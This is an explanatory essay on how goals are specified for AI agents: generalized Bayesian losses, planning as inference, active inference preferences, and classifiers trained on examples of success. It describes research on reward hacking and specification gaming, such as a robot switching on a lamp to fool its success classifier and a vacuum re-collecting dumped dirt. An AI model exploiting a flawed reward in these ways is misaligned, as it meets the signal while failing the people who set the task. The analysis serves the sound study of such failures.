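Suppose the robot's designer wants to estimate the median number of minutes by which the owner comes home late, counting early arrivals as negative. The loss for a median is the distance between the candidate and the observation. She has three records, of 2, 3 and 10 minutes, and considers two candidates, 3 and 5, equally probable beforehand. The total loss is 1 + 0 + 7 = 8 for a median of 3, and 3 + 2 + 5 = 10 for a median of 5. Weighting each candidate by e^(−total loss) makes 3 more probable than 5 by a factor of e², about 7.4. She seems to have reached this result without having to say how arrival times vary.

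Bissiri and colleagues derive the rule by treating the choice of a posterior as a decision. The best posterior balances low average loss against closeness to the prior. They require coherence, meaning that the researcher must reach the same posterior whether she takes two observations together or one after the other. Within a broad family of measures of closeness, only the KL divergence satisfies this, and using it leads to the exponential in the rule. Levine's repaired objective makes the same trade-off for a single decision, with a uniform prior and with average reward in place of average loss.

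Using a loss instead of a full likelihood can save work. Bissiri and colleagues applied the method to 918 patients with colon cancer, looking for links between survival and 15,608 genetic markers. A full likelihood would have had to describe how the underlying risk changes over time, which they were not studying. They took their loss from a part of the likelihood that leaves this out.

Losses can also use information that isn't ordinary data. Suppose an expert declares that θ is close to zero. Bayes' rule would need a probability model of what experts declare, which nobody has. A loss of wθ² can turn the remark into an update without one, where the positive number w sets how strongly to take the remark. Conditioning on O = 1 is similar. The robot's designer has stated that its steps should be optimal, though the robot has not observed that they were, and exp(reward) determines how strongly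 the statement counts.

### When a loss is a likelihood after all

Bissiri and colleagues regard the result as a valid update of beliefs. McAlinn and Takanashi (2026), in *When Is Generalized Bayes Bayesian?*, accept this only for a particular class of losses. They write the update as prior × exp(−η × loss), where the positive number η is the learning rate, which controls how strongly the data count. They then prove that it matches an ordinary Bayesian update if and only if

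loss(θ, x) = −(1/η) × log p(x | θ) + c(x),

where p(x | θ) is a genuine likelihood and c(x) depends on the data alone. In words, the loss has to be a negative log-likelihood, apart from its scale and a term that is the same for every θ.

If the two updates agree for every observation, then exp(−η × loss) and the likelihood can differ only by a factor that doesn't involve θ, which cancels when the posterior is normalized. Taking logarithms gives the formula.

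To check whether a loss corresponds to a likelihood, McAlinn and Takanashi suggest summing exp(−η × loss) over all possible observations for each θ. A likelihood must sum to one for every θ. If the sums are finite and all equal, dividing by their common value gives a likelihood, and the update is ordinary Bayes.

The designer's loss for the median passes the test because the area under exp(−η|x − θ|) is 2/η for every θ. Dividing by that area gives the Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at θ and falls away exponentially on both sides. So she has unknowingly specified how arrival times vary, and she can check this model against the records. If the owner's arrival times form two separate clusters, the model is wrong. The estimate will still approach the true median as records accumulate, but the posterior may be too narrow or too wide.

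McAlinn and Takanashi give y²/(2σ²) as an example of a loss that fails, where y is an observation and σ is the unknown spread of the data. This is most of a normal distribution's negative log-likelihood, but it lacks the term log σ. For any non-zero observation, the loss falls as σ grows, so the update favours a larger spread. With η = 1 and a single observation of 1, it favours σ = 10 over σ = 1 by a factor of 1.6, whereas the complete normal likelihood favours σ = 1 by a factor of 6. Adding a term that depends only on the data cannot fix this loss. Such a term only reweights the observations, and exp(−loss) rises with σ for every non-zero observation, so its total over possible observations still rises with σ.

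McAlinn and Takanashi state the test without cautioning that a loss can fail it because of a term that depends only on the data. Squared error, (x − θ)², passes because a bell curve has the same area wherever its centre is. Adding x² leaves the posterior unchanged, since x² is the same for every θ, but the area now shrinks as θ moves away from zero, so the loss fails. A pass is conclusive, but a failure counts only after someone has looked for a data-only term and removed it.

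When a loss does fail, McAlinn and Takanashi call the result a decision posterior. Its weights are the probabilities with which a randomised rule chooses θ, and the prior is a default that the rule is penalised for departing from. They add that someone who only maximises expected utility has no reason to randomise, except between options that tie for best. Spread-out weights require a further preference, such as a wish to stay close to the default. Similarly, the robot sweeps one table in eleven because the method maximises entropy along with reward, not because its reward is uncertain.

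The dispute with Bissiri and colleagues is partly about the word "belief", but it also matters in practice. A loss that is not a log-likelihood does not define a probability distribution over observations, so a statistician cannot simulate data from it for a posterior predictive check.

Comparing two models by how probable each makes the data also becomes unreliable when a loss replaces the likelihood. McAlinn and Takanashi show that adding a data-only term c(x) to the loss leaves the posterior unchanged but multiplies the quantity that replaces this probability by exp(−ηc(x)). Two analysts can therefore have identical posteriors and report opposite evidence about which model is better. McAlinn and Takanashi recommend scoring each method on its predictions of new data instead. This requires the researcher to specify a predictive distribution for each θ, which brings back some of the modelling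 she hoped to avoid.

### A free number, and data that can set it

A complete likelihood would have fixed the learning rate. In the example of the late owner, the designer measured time in minutes, and the data favoured a median of 3 over 5 by 7.4 to 1. If she had used seconds, the losses would have differed by 120 instead of 2, and the same three records would have favoured 3 by a factor of more than 10⁵⁰. In hours, the factor would have been 1.03. Unless the learning rate changes with the units, the choice of units can determine whether three arrivals make her almost certain or barely change her beliefs.

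A rate that is too high makes the posterior overconfident, and one that is too low wastes data. Bissiri and colleagues offer several ways to choose the rate, such as deciding how many observations the prior is worth or matching the posterior's intervals to conventional confidence intervals. Lyddon, Holmes and Walker (2017) still called the choice an open problem in *General Bayesian Updating and the Loss-Likelihood Bootstrap*.

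They propose setting the learning rate from the data. They give the observations random weights, find the θ that minimizes the weighted loss, and repeat this many times. The spread of the resulting values shows how much the data determine θ. They then choose the learning rate that, in large samples, gives the posterior the same amount of information about θ as the distribution of these values. When θ is a single number, the rate is J/I, where J is the curvature of the average loss at its minimum and I is the average squared slope of the loss there.

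With squared error, J is 2 and I is 4σ², where σ² is the variance of the data, so the rate is 1/(2σ²), the same factor that multiplies the squared error in a normal log-likelihood. The rate also cancels the effect of changing units. Going from minutes to seconds multiplies the squared errors by 3,600 and divides the rate by 3,600.

The temperature in planning as inference plays the same role as the learning rate, since dividing the reward by a temperature is equivalent to multiplying it by a rate. But the method of Lyddon and colleagues needs observations that vary, because it measures how much the estimate changes when some observations are given more weight. The robot's only evidence about optimality is O = 1 at every step, which the designer set herself, so she has to choose the temperature by deciding how often she will let the robot take a worse option.

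### The optimality variable passes the test

Given a state and an action, O is 1 with probability exp(reward) and 0 with probability 1 − exp(reward). If the reward is zero or negative, these are valid probabilities that sum to one. In the example with three trajectories, if each is a single step, the probabilities of O = 1 are 1, 0.37 and 0.14, and those of O = 0 are 0, 0.63 and 0.86. By McAlinn and Takanashi's standard, exp(reward) is therefore a genuine likelihood, and conditioning on O = 1 is ordinary Bayesian updating.

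However, any reward that is never positive passes this test, including one that rewards the robot for flattening card houses, because the probability of O = 0 is set to whatever brings the total to one. The test shows only that the numbers have the form of a likelihood. Checking whether that likelihood is true would require comparing it with observations, but nobody ever observes O.

Subtracting 5 from each of the robot's three rewards doesn't change its behavior at all, but it lowers the probability that tidying around the cards counts as optimal from 100% to 0.7%. The probabilities of O therefore mean little. If people recorded O, a few dozen records would be enough to reject one of these two models. Because they don't, the designer can use either model, and no record will ever show that it is wrong.

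Levine notes that the variable O is optional. A designer can delete it, multiply each trajectory's probability directly by exp(reward), and get the same posterior. Rewards can then be positive, since exp(reward) no longer has to be a probability.

Other parts of the model make predictions that can be tested. The robot's designer can have it carry a hundred card houses to a shelf, and if 80 collapse instead of about 50, she can correct the model's probability of collapse. No similar experiment would show her whether tidying around the cards should count as optimal. She could, however, ask people to watch the robot and mark each step as good enough or not. O would then be an ordinary observation, and exp(reward) would be a prediction of people's verdicts that could be wrong.

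## Goals written as prior preferences in active inference

Active inference does not use the invented variable O. The designer writes the goal as a probability distribution over things the agent can observe, such as sensor readings, and the agent acts to make its observations resemble that distribution. Neuroscientists developed the theory to explain perception and action in animals, and engineers have since used it to build artificial agents. Some supporters say that this approach avoids the difficulty of writing a reward function.

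### How the agent chooses a plan

Suppose the cleaning robot can't tell directly whether the card house is standing. Its sensor should read "safe" when the cards are standing and "unsafe" when they have fallen, but it is wrong 10% of the time. *Active inference* (Sajid, Ball and colleagues, 2019) describes how such an agent decides what to do.

1. The agent has a generative model, which describes how hidden states of the world change and how they produce observations. For the robot, the hidden state is whether the cards are standing. The model includes the likelihood of each reading in each state, here 0.9 and 0.1.
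2. The agent uses the model and its readings so far to infer the current state.
3. For each plan, meaning a sequence of actions, it predicts how probable each future reading would be.
4. It compares these predictions with its prior preferences, which are the probabilities that stand for what it wants to observe.
5. It gives each plan a score called the expected free energy, and favours plans with low scores.

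For one time step, the expected free energy of a plan is risk plus ambiguity:

G(plan) = KL[Q(o | plan) ‖ P(o | C)] + the average of H[P(o | s)] over Q(s | plan).

Here o is a reading, s is a hidden state, C stands for the preferences, and Q marks the agent's predictions. The risk is the KL divergence between the predicted readings and the preferred ones. The ambiguity is the entropy H of the readings once the state is known, so it measures how uninformative the sensor is. A sensor that errs 10% of the time has an ambiguity of 0.33 in either state. If a plan switched off the lights, so that the sensor was right only half the time, the ambiguity would be 0.69.

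The robot has three plans, and the designer is considering three strengths of preference for a "safe" reading. All three plans have the same ambiguity, so only the risk affects which plan the robot chooses.

| Plan | Chance the cards survive | Chance of a "safe" reading | Risk if the preference is 80% | Risk if it is 90% | Risk if it is 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean around the table | 100% | 90% | 0.04 | 0 | 0.14 |
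| Dust the table gently | 87.5% | 80% | 0 | 0.04 | 0.43 |
| Wipe the table | 50% | 50% | 0.22 | 0.51 | 1.61 |

With a preference of 80% for "safe" readings, the robot's top-ranked plan is to dust the table, which destroys one card house in eight. A designer might write 80% to express a fairly strong wish for "safe" readings, but the risk term treats it as a target frequency, and dusting the table produces "safe" readings exactly 80% of the time.

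Sajid and colleagues also write the expected free energy in an equivalent form, as minus the average log preference minus the information the agent expects to gain about the hidden state. This form explains the robot's odd choice. If it cleans around the table, it already knows the cards are standing and learns nothing from the sensor. If it dusts the table, it learns something from the reading about whether the cards survived, and with a preference of only 80% this information outweighs the extra "unsafe" readings. An ordinary planner with the log preferences as its reward would clean around the table in all three cases.

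The information term is often useful. If the card house's location is uncertain, a robot will search for it without a separate bonus for exploring. But the designer has to make the prior preferences strong enough to outweigh this term when the two conflict.

### Testing the claim that rewards are unnecessary

Sajid and colleagues point out that reward functions are hard to write and that agents learn bad behaviour from poor ones. They claim that "active inference bypasses this problem" by replacing the reward with prior beliefs about preferred outcomes. Later in the paper, they grant that the distinction is "in one sense" false, because a reward can be read as a log preference and vice versa.

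For the robot, an 80% preference for "safe" is equivalent to a reward difference of 1.4 between the two readings, and a 99% preference to a difference of 4.6. Choosing the percentage is therefore no easier than choosing the reward.

Sajid and colleagues' experiments support this reading. An agent has up to 15 moves to fetch a Frisbee on a frozen lake of nine squares and must avoid a hole. The Frisbee is on one of two squares and the hole is on the other. In the main experiments, they set the preferences by hand, at +4 for the rewarding outcome and −4 for the unrewarding one, on a logarithmic scale. The agent therefore expects finding the Frisbee to be about 3,000 (e⁸) times as likely as falling in the hole.

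They then gave matching goals to an active inference agent and to a Bayesian reinforcement learning agent, which plans with a probability model but maximises a reward.

| What the goal includes | Bayesian reinforcement learning, average score | Active inference, average score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 39.94 | 44.00 |
| A penalty for the hole only | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| A reward for the Frisbee only | 99.74 | 99.50 |
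| A reward for the Frisbee and a penalty for the hole | 99.77 | 99.52 |

The penalty on its own is a misspecified goal, and both agents failed in the same way when given it. Neither had any reason to look for the Frisbee, and the hole could be on either of the two squares, so they avoided both squares until they ran out of moves. Writing the goal as a preference did not keep the designers from forgetting half of it.

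In a version where the Frisbee and the hole swapped places five times over 500 attempts, active inference averaged 98.90, compared with 64.39 for Bayesian reinforcement learning. But the researchers had built the two possible layouts into the active inference agent's generative model, so after a swap it only had to infer which layout it was in, while the other agent had to unlearn evidence from hundreds of attempts. Sajid and colleagues acknowledge that the Bayesian reinforcement learning agent might have done as well with further design choices. The advantage came from a better description of the lake, which anyone can check against the lake itself, and not from how the researchers wrote the goal.

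### Where the goal sits in the model

In *On the Relationship of Active Inference and Control as Inference*, Millidge, Seth and colleagues (2020) find that active inference and planning as inference differ mainly in where they encode the goal. Planning as inference encodes it in the likelihood of O and leaves the model of the world unbiased. Active inference instead biases the model's prior over observations, so that the agent expects to observe what it prefers.

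This difference affects how the agents explore. The active inference objective includes the information term when the goal is in the prior. Millidge and colleagues find no such term in planning as inference, where agents explore by making their actions more random. If the goal is in the likelihood of the observations instead, and the agent can see the state directly, active inference and planning as inference have the same objective.

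Writing goals as prior preferences also makes faults harder to find. In planning as inference, an engineer can test the model of the world against data separately from the goal. Millidge and colleagues describe active inference as giving up this separation, because one distribution has to both describe the world and express the goal. If the robot expects "safe" readings 99% of the time and gets them 80% of the time, the engineer can't tell from the mismatch whether the robot has a poor model of card houses or has failed to achieve its goal.

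In *Reframing the Expected Free Energy*, Champion, Bowman and colleagues avoid the confusion by keeping the preferences out of the generative model. They point out that the model already implies a probability for each reading, so the preferences have to be a separate target distribution. This makes the world model testable again, but the preferences are then a prior in name only, because data can't count against them. If readings are "unsafe" 20% of the time, that is evidence against a model that predicted 1%, but it gives the designer no reason to want fewer "safe" readings.

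Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, objects to describing goals as predictions. He imagines a lizard that moves to warm places when it is cold and to cool places when it is hot, because its brain runs a reinforcement learning algorithm with temperature as the reward. Someone could also say that the lizard "predicts" a constant body temperature and acts to make the prediction come true. Byrnes thinks this description adds confusion without any benefit and is further from how the lizard's brain works.

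A defender of active inference replies that the theory is more general than reinforcement learning, which it includes as a limiting case, and that it explains goals simply as beliefs about the future. This account also covers systems such as language models, which he thinks the concept of reward fits poorly. He concedes that if the lizard's brain runs a known reinforcement learning algorithm, describing that algorithm is more precise.

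For someone who has to specify a goal, Byrnes is mostly right. Calling the goal a "prior" suggests that data could correct it, which they can't, and the designer still has to choose the same numbers. But his objection is about redescribing an agent that already works in some other way. An agent built to minimise expected free energy can behave differently from a reward maximiser, as the robot does when its preference is 80%, and its designer needs the theory to understand why.

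### Preferences that no state could produce

In the robot's case, even a preference of 99% runs into trouble. The sensor reads "safe" 90% of the time when the cards are standing and 10% of the time when they have fallen. If the robot gives probability p to the cards standing, the probability of a "safe" reading is

0.9p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.1 + 0.8p.

This has a maximum of 0.9, which occurs when the robot is certain that the cards are standing. To get 0.99, p would have to be 1.11, and the probability that the cards have fallen would be −0.11. So no belief about the card house corresponds to a 99% preference for "safe" readings.

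Champion and colleagues show that this is a general problem. Let A be the table of likelihoods, with a column for each state. If the target uses the same likelihoods as the generative model, the preferences over observations, Co, and the preferences over states, Cs, must satisfy

Co = A × Cs.

The designer can therefore choose any preferences over states and calculate the matching preferences over observations. If she starts with observations, she can choose only weighted averages of A's columns. In the researchers' example, a sensor is right 60% of the time and the designer wants one reading to occur 80% of the time. The formula then assigns the two states preferences of 2 and −1, which aren't probabilities, and rescaling doesn't help. With that sensor, a coherent preference for either reading must be between 40% and 60%. A designer can choose any preferences over observations only if each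 state always produces its own distinct observation.

According to Champion and colleagues, this matters when someone needs preferences over both states and observations, or wants to move between versions of expected free energy that use one or the other. An agent that uses only preferences over observations can still plan sensibly. In the robot's table, for example, a preference of 99% ranks the three plans correctly and separates them more clearly than 90% does, although the designer can't translate that preference into a statement about the cards.

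They consider it safer to write preferences over states, because such preferences are always valid. In larger systems, however, a neural network often learns its own internal states, and a designer may not be able to find the one that represents "the cards are standing". She then has to write preferences over observations, where the constraint applies.

Designers can check this constraint on paper before the robot moves, much like the calculations of crash risk for driving rewards. But the check catches only impossible preferences, and many bad preferences are possible. For example, a 10% preference for "safe" readings passes the check, even though it corresponds to wanting the card house flattened every time.

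### How much of the route the designer writes

Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025), in *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, observe that researchers had paid hardly any attention to how to specify preferences or what difference the choice makes. They say that specifying preferences "effectively corresponds" to designing a reward function, and that builders of larger active inference agents commonly take the reward from an existing environment and treat it as the preferred observation.

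Their experiment used a grid of nine tiles. Each agent started in the top left corner and had to reach the bottom right corner, which took four moves. It could see where it was but had to learn what its actions did. Of the 256 possible four-move plans, six succeeded. The agents' preferences varied in two ways. First, hard preferences put nearly all the probability on one tile, while soft preferences spread it over several tiles according to their distance from the goal. Second, some agents had the same preferences throughout, while others had goal shaping, meaning separate preferences for each time step that led the agent along a route. Ten agents of each type made 200 attempts.

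| Preferences | Same throughout | Separate for each step |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | A sharp drop around attempt 50, then at least 60% of agents succeeded in most attempts | All agents succeeded from attempt 8 onwards |
| Soft | A deeper drop around attempt 50, then at least 60% succeeded in most attempts | Slower to learn, with some failures after attempt 17 |

Without shaping, agents with soft preferences were on the goal tile 15% of the time overall, compared with 14.2% for agents with hard preferences. The maximum possible is 20%, because an agent needs four of its five time steps to reach the tile. With ten agents of each type, such a small difference is weak evidence that soft preferences work better.

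The researchers had given the whole route, tile by tile, to the agents that never failed after attempt 8. This is feasible on nine tiles, but a designer who could specify such a route through a real house would already have solved most of the planning problem. Giving agents the route also made them learn less about the grid. Agents without this shaping found all six routes, and Torresan and colleagues suggest that these agents might cope better if one route were blocked, though the researchers did not test this.

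The failures without shaping come partly from the formula for risk, which can rate an untried plan as less risky than one that works. Suppose the agent prefers the goal tile with probability 92% and each of the other eight tiles with probability 1%. A successful plan that it knows well takes it across three other tiles and then to the goal, so the plan's risk is 4.6 + 4.6 + 4.6 + 0.1, or 13.9. With a plan it has never tried, the agent thinks it is equally likely to be on any of the nine tiles at each step. This spread-out prediction is closer to the preferred distribution than a confident prediction of the wrong tile, so the risk is 1.9 per step, or 7.6 over four steps.

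If the log preferences were ordinary rewards, the familiar plan would score −13.9 and the unknown plan −16.4, and the agent would choose correctly. Torresan and colleagues found that some failing plans became more probable than successful ones in their agents. The damage was limited because the agents also considered how well each plan explained their observations, and they chose the action with the most support across all plans, which was usually a good one. The researchers add that trying unfamiliar plans helps the agent learn where they lead. But nobody had asked for this exploration, which came from comparing distributions when the agent's beliefs were vague. The designer could not have seen it by looking at the preferences.

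### Preferences learned from the agent's own experience

Designers can also let the agent learn its preferences. In Sajid and colleagues' version, the agent starts with equal preferences, counts the outcomes it observes, and comes to prefer those with higher counts. If the robot starts with a count of one for each reading and then gets three "unsafe" readings, its preference for "safe" falls from 1/2 to 1/5, so a few early accidents are enough to make it prefer "unsafe" readings.

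This happened in Sajid and colleagues' frozen lake experiments, where agents that first fell into the hole repeatedly came to prefer it, and agents that first found the Frisbee came to prefer the Frisbee. An agent that was also learning about the lake explored at first, but after five trials it went straight to the hole.

They count this as a success, because they define success as learning a consistent way of behaving and keeping to it, which an agent in a hole does. They consider it an advantage that learned preferences are for outcomes the agent can reach. But they accept that for someone with a particular task in mind, it is "clearly undesirable for agents to develop ulterior motives". A designer who wants the agent to reach the Frisbee would have to arrange its early experience so that it finds the Frisbee first, which requires knowing what she wants and how to steer the agent towards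 it.

Learning doesn't guarantee coherent preferences either, and Champion and colleagues leave open whether learned preferences fit the likelihood. With the robot's way of counting, 20 "safe" readings in a row would produce a preference of 21/22, or 95%, above the sensor's limit of 90%. Even if the cards always stood, this would happen to about one robot in eight. More readings would bring the preference back towards 90%, but they wouldn't correct a preference for holes.

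### Preferences learned from experts

Shin, Kim and Hwang (2021), in *Prior Preference Learning from Experts*, call the choice of prior preferences "the same question" as the design of rewards, and try to answer it with demonstrations. They train a neural network to predict an expert's next observation from the current one. The agent uses the predicted probabilities as its preferences, and its reward combines their logarithm with a term for gaining information. The method is therefore a form of inverse reinforcement learning.

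One of their tasks shows why this can help. A car in a valley has too weak an engine to drive straight up to the goal, so it must first back away to build up speed. The usual hand-written preference, a bell curve centred on the goal, penalises backing away. Shin and colleagues report that agents with such a preference learned little, whereas agents with preferences from experts learned the task. The expert's observations include the detour, so the designer doesn't have to anticipate it.

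The method used 5,000 pairs of observations for each of three standard control tasks. On the two tasks where Shin and colleagues could run a full comparison, it did better than an older inverse reinforcement learning method, although that method had to use a coarser description of the state. Simply imitating the expert's actions worked about as well on the car task and better on the pole-balancing task. So the evidence favours learning from experts over a crude hand-written preference, but it doesn't show that active inference adds much to the demonstrations. The information term made no significant difference. Shin and colleagues say the method is still of limited practical use because they tested it only on simple tasks and found the learning unstable.

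They also say that their approach avoids the ill-posedness of inverse reinforcement learning, where many rewards fit the same behaviour. It produces a single answer, but only because it defines the reward as the log-probability of what the expert would see next. If human cleaners knock over a card house in one home in twenty, a robot that learns from them will treat a fallen card house as something the cleaners want 5% of the time. Christiano's objection applies fully, since the method doesn't separate what the experts wanted from what they got wrong.

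The agent can therefore learn the designer's goal only if the experts already pursue it well. In these experiments they did, because they came from a public collection of agents trained by reinforcement learning. The goal was thus first specified as a reward function that somebody wrote by hand.

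## Goals given as examples of success

A user who can't write a reward and has no expert for the robot to copy may still be able to photograph the finished job, even if she doesn't know how to do it. The robot learns from the photographs how probable success is in each state it reaches. The likelihood then comes from data about an event that people can see, so this is the strongest case for the view that likelihoods are easier to specify than rewards.

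In *Variational Inverse Control with Events*, Fu, Singh and colleagues (2018) turned this idea into a method called VICE. They start from planning as inference but replace the invented optimality variable with an event in the world, such as a block reaching its target. The reward is still a log-likelihood, log p(e = 1 | state, action), where e is 1 if the event happens at that time step. The designer decides when the event should happen, which Fu and colleagues call choosing a query, and the robot learns the event's probability from examples.

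### Always, at the end, or at least once

A goal can require the event to happen at every time step, at one particular step, or at least once. Suppose the event is that the room is tidy and the card house is standing, and the robot has two plans for the next three steps. The first plan keeps the room fairly tidy, and the event has a probability of 0.6 at each step. The second plan tidies the room thoroughly and then tips out the toy box, so the event has probabilities of 0.95, 0.1 and 0.1 at the three steps.

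| Query | Fairly tidy throughout | Tidied, then toys tipped out |
|---|---|---|
| At every step | 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.22 | 0.95 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 |
| At the last step | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| At least once | 1 − 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.94 | 1 − 0.05 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.96 |

Fu and colleagues expect "at least once" to be the most widely useful query, because people often don't care when a job gets done. A vacuum cleaner rewarded for picking up dirt can dump the dirt and pick it up again for more reward. Under "at least once", it gains nothing by repeating the event, but it also has no reason to keep the floor clean afterwards. The same photographs of a tidy room are compatible with all three queries, so the designer has to choose one.

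In a test with hand-written event probabilities, a simulated arm threw a block at a target. On average, the block came within 0.25 of the target with "at least once" and 0.36 with "at every step", but this is weak evidence because there were five trials and a spread of about 0.2. A simulated running robot showed a larger gap, 0.97 against 2.01. The 2.01 must be an error or in different units, because the same runs had an average distance of 1.33, and a minimum can't exceed an average.

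### Training the classifier against the robot

VICE learns the event's probability in a loop.

1. The user supplies examples of states in which the event has happened.
2. The robot follows its current policy and records the states it reaches.
3. A classifier learns to tell the user's examples from the robot's own states.
4. The robot improves its policy, using the classifier's output as a reward, and goes back to step 2.

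The classifier outputs D = p/(p + π), where p is the learned score for the event and π is the policy's probability for the action, so log D − log(1 − D) = log p − log π. The first term rewards the robot for results that resemble the examples, and the second rewards it for varying its actions.

A classifier needs failures as well as successes, and the user has supplied only successes. VICE treats the robot's own states as failures and keeps updating them. Fu and colleagues compared this with training the classifier once, using failures from a robot moving at random, and then leaving it fixed. They also tested a robot that received a reward of 1 whenever it was actually in the goal region. The table gives the average final distance from the goal over five trials. Where there are two figures, the first is for "at every step" and the second is for "at least once".

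| Task | Success examples | Fixed classifier | VICE | True signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steer through a maze | 1,000 | 0.35, 0.37 | 0.20, 0.23 | 0.11 |
| Crawl to a point 3 m away | 500 | 2.71, 3.93 | 0.64, 0.62 | 1.61 |
| Push a block to a target | 10,000 | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.09, 0.11 | 0.17 |

With the fixed classifier and the "at least once" query, the crawling robot finished farther from its goal than it had started. *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (Singh, Yang and colleagues, 2019) explains how this kind of failure arises. The robot reaches states unlike any in the classifier's training data, the classifier wrongly gives some of them high scores, and reinforcement learning steers the robot towards those. For example, a robot moving at random hardly leaves its starting point, so a classifier could separate successes from failures by distance from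 the start. A robot trained on that classifier could earn a high reward by crawling away in any direction. The final distances don't show which way the robot went, so this is only a possible explanation.

On two tasks, VICE did better than training with the true signal. The true signal stays at zero until the robot reaches the goal, while the classifier's output can rise as the robot gets closer. On the pushing task, VICE did about as well as a hand-written reward based on the block's position, which isn't available to a robot with only a camera.

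Ten thousand examples are a lot to ask of a user. Singh and colleagues reduced the number to 80 photographs per task by having a real robot query the user during training. At regular intervals, the robot showed the user the recent state that the classifier rated most likely to be a success and asked whether the task was done. The researchers chose high-scoring states because a robot exploits a classifier by finding failures that the classifier scores as successes. Asking about the states where the classifier was least certain worked less well. These are the success rates over ten trials.

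| Task | Fixed classifier | Questions only | VICE only | VICE with questions | Questions asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a mug onto a coaster | 0% | 60% | 0% | 100% | 25 |
| Drape a cloth over a box | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 50 |
| Put a book on a shelf | 0% | 0% | 60% | 100% | 75 |

For the cloth, the researchers also tried a hand-written reward based on the gripper's distance from its final position. The gripper moved there in a straight line and failed to drape the cloth.

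These results support the proponents. Nobody wrote a formula for a well-draped cloth or built a sensor to detect one, and a few dozen yes-or-no answers corrected the learned reward. But people still had to choose the photographs, the source of the failures and the query.

### A lamp in every photograph

Suppose the owner photographs her tidy room 80 times, always in the evening with the lamp on. The robot practises during the day with the lamp off. A fixed classifier can perfectly separate her photographs from the robot's failures by whether the lamp is on. The robot then earns its full reward by switching the lamp on and leaving the toys on the floor.

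VICE corrects part of this error. Once the robot has switched the lamp on in a messy room, VICE adds that state to the failures, so the classifier also has to use tidiness to separate successes from failures. The robot learns to tidy up, but it also learns to switch on the lamp, since the lamp is still on in every example of success.

The error is more serious if the robot can't reproduce the irrelevant feature. The window is dark in the evening photographs, and the robot can't make it dark at noon. Suppose the classifier is trained on equal numbers of photographs and robot states. At first, tidiness alone perfectly separates the photographs from the robot states. Once the robot tidies the room in 90% of its attempts, a classifier that uses only tidiness is right 55% of the time, while one that uses only the window is right every time. Training therefore makes the classifier rely more on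 the window, and the robot's reward for tidying shrinks as it gets better at tidying.

*Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2019) describes this process in a closely related method that uses expert behaviour as its examples, and reports that the process lowers performance in practice. *Regularizing Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance* (2023) adds that pooling demonstrations from several sources, a common practice, can create such misleading associations.

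A few daytime photographs of the tidy room would reveal the problem at once, but more evening photographs won't, and neither will testing the classifier on evening photographs that the owner held back. The robot's questions can also help with the window. The robot's own states are all in daytime, so it may well ask about a tidy daytime room, and when the owner says yes, the picture joins the examples. The questions help less with the lamp, because a tidy room scores higher with the lamp on, so the robot is unlikely to ask about a tidy room with the lamp off.

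This kind of error is much easier to repair than the errors Christiano worries about. The owner can tell from a picture whether her room is tidy, so nobody has to infer what she wants from behaviour that may include mistakes. But somebody has to notice that the lamp might matter, or vary the photographs enough that the lamp can't matter.

### Successes without the failed attempts

Even varied photographs don't determine the likelihood. Eysenbach, Levine and Salakhutdinov (2021), in *Replacing Rewards with Examples*, call the general task example-based control and write the probability that a state counts as success as

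p(e = 1 | state) = p(state | e = 1) / p(state) × p(e = 1),

where all the probabilities on the right describe the user. The photographs show how often each state appears among her successes, p(state | e = 1). They don't show how often she was in that state altogether, p(state).

Suppose the owner's photographs show 90 games put away properly on a shelf at eye level and ten on a shelf near the floor. She may have tried the eye-level shelf 100 times and the low one ten times, for success rates of 90% and 100%. Or she may have tried them 90 and 100 times, for rates of 100% and 10%. The photographs are the same either way, so the success rates can't be determined from them.

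One way to fill the gap is to assume that the user visits states as often as they appear in the robot's data. Eysenbach and colleagues point out that earlier methods, including VICE, made this assumption without stating it. The assumption can be badly wrong. If 90% of the robot's data comes from the low shelf, which is easier to reach, the formula rates the high shelf 81 times as likely as the low one to count as success. The other way is to plan for the worst case among all the things the user might have done. A robot that does this tries to reach many of the examples instead of only the easiest, so it copes better if some of them were mistakes.

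Their own method trains a single classifier to predict whether the robot will succeed later. The classifier learns to give high scores to the user's examples and low scores to ordinary states, but it also raises a state's score when the next state has a good chance of leading to success. The method needs no separate reward model, although Eysenbach and colleagues prove that in simple settings it is equivalent to maximising a reward proportional to p(e = 1 | state).

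With 200 examples for each of seven simulated tasks, the method beat every alternative, including VICE. It learned to hammer in a nail, a task on which no other method made progress. But it failed when the researchers gave it complete expert demonstrations, which contain many states where the job isn't finished. The classifier's probabilities also didn't match how often the robot succeeded. A statistician checking those probabilities against data would reject the model, even though the robot performed well.

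### One success detector for many tasks

By 2026, many researchers were using vision-language models, which take images and text as input, to judge robots on any task. The user describes the task in a sentence, and the model scores a video of the robot's attempt. The examples come from large shared collections of robot videos, and almost all the videos show successes.

Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, created the missing failures by cutting successful videos short and by pairing videos with the wrong instruction. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot became a failed attempt to clean the pot. Their models score each attempt from 1 to 5. Training on these failures reduced the smaller model's average error from 1.45 points to 0.85, but on a test set that contained failures made in the same way. On real attempts scored by people, the errors were 0.80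 without the created failures and 0.81 with them.

The larger model still gave useful rewards. Lee and colleagues trained a real robot arm on two tasks and measured its success over 20 trials.

| Source of the reward | Move a toy monkey onto a towel | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 5% | 10% |
| A person | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

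*Position: Good Embodied Reward Models Need Bad Behavior Data* (Tian, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) addresses the scarcity of failures. It compares three reward models with people's rankings of real robot attempts. The models ordered 72–77% of pairs as people did when robots picked up and placed objects, but only 52–62% when robots used tools, where guessing would give 50%. When a robot pouring nuts onto a plate spilled some of them, two of the models kept raising its score.

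Tian and colleagues then gave one model examples of failure. Written descriptions hardly helped. Videos of real failures improved accuracy by about 8% on simple tasks, and adding a score for each moment of the failed attempt improved it by about 10% even on the hardest tasks. The descriptions came from people who had judged the same tasks, so the experiment doesn't show how much failures on one task would help with another.

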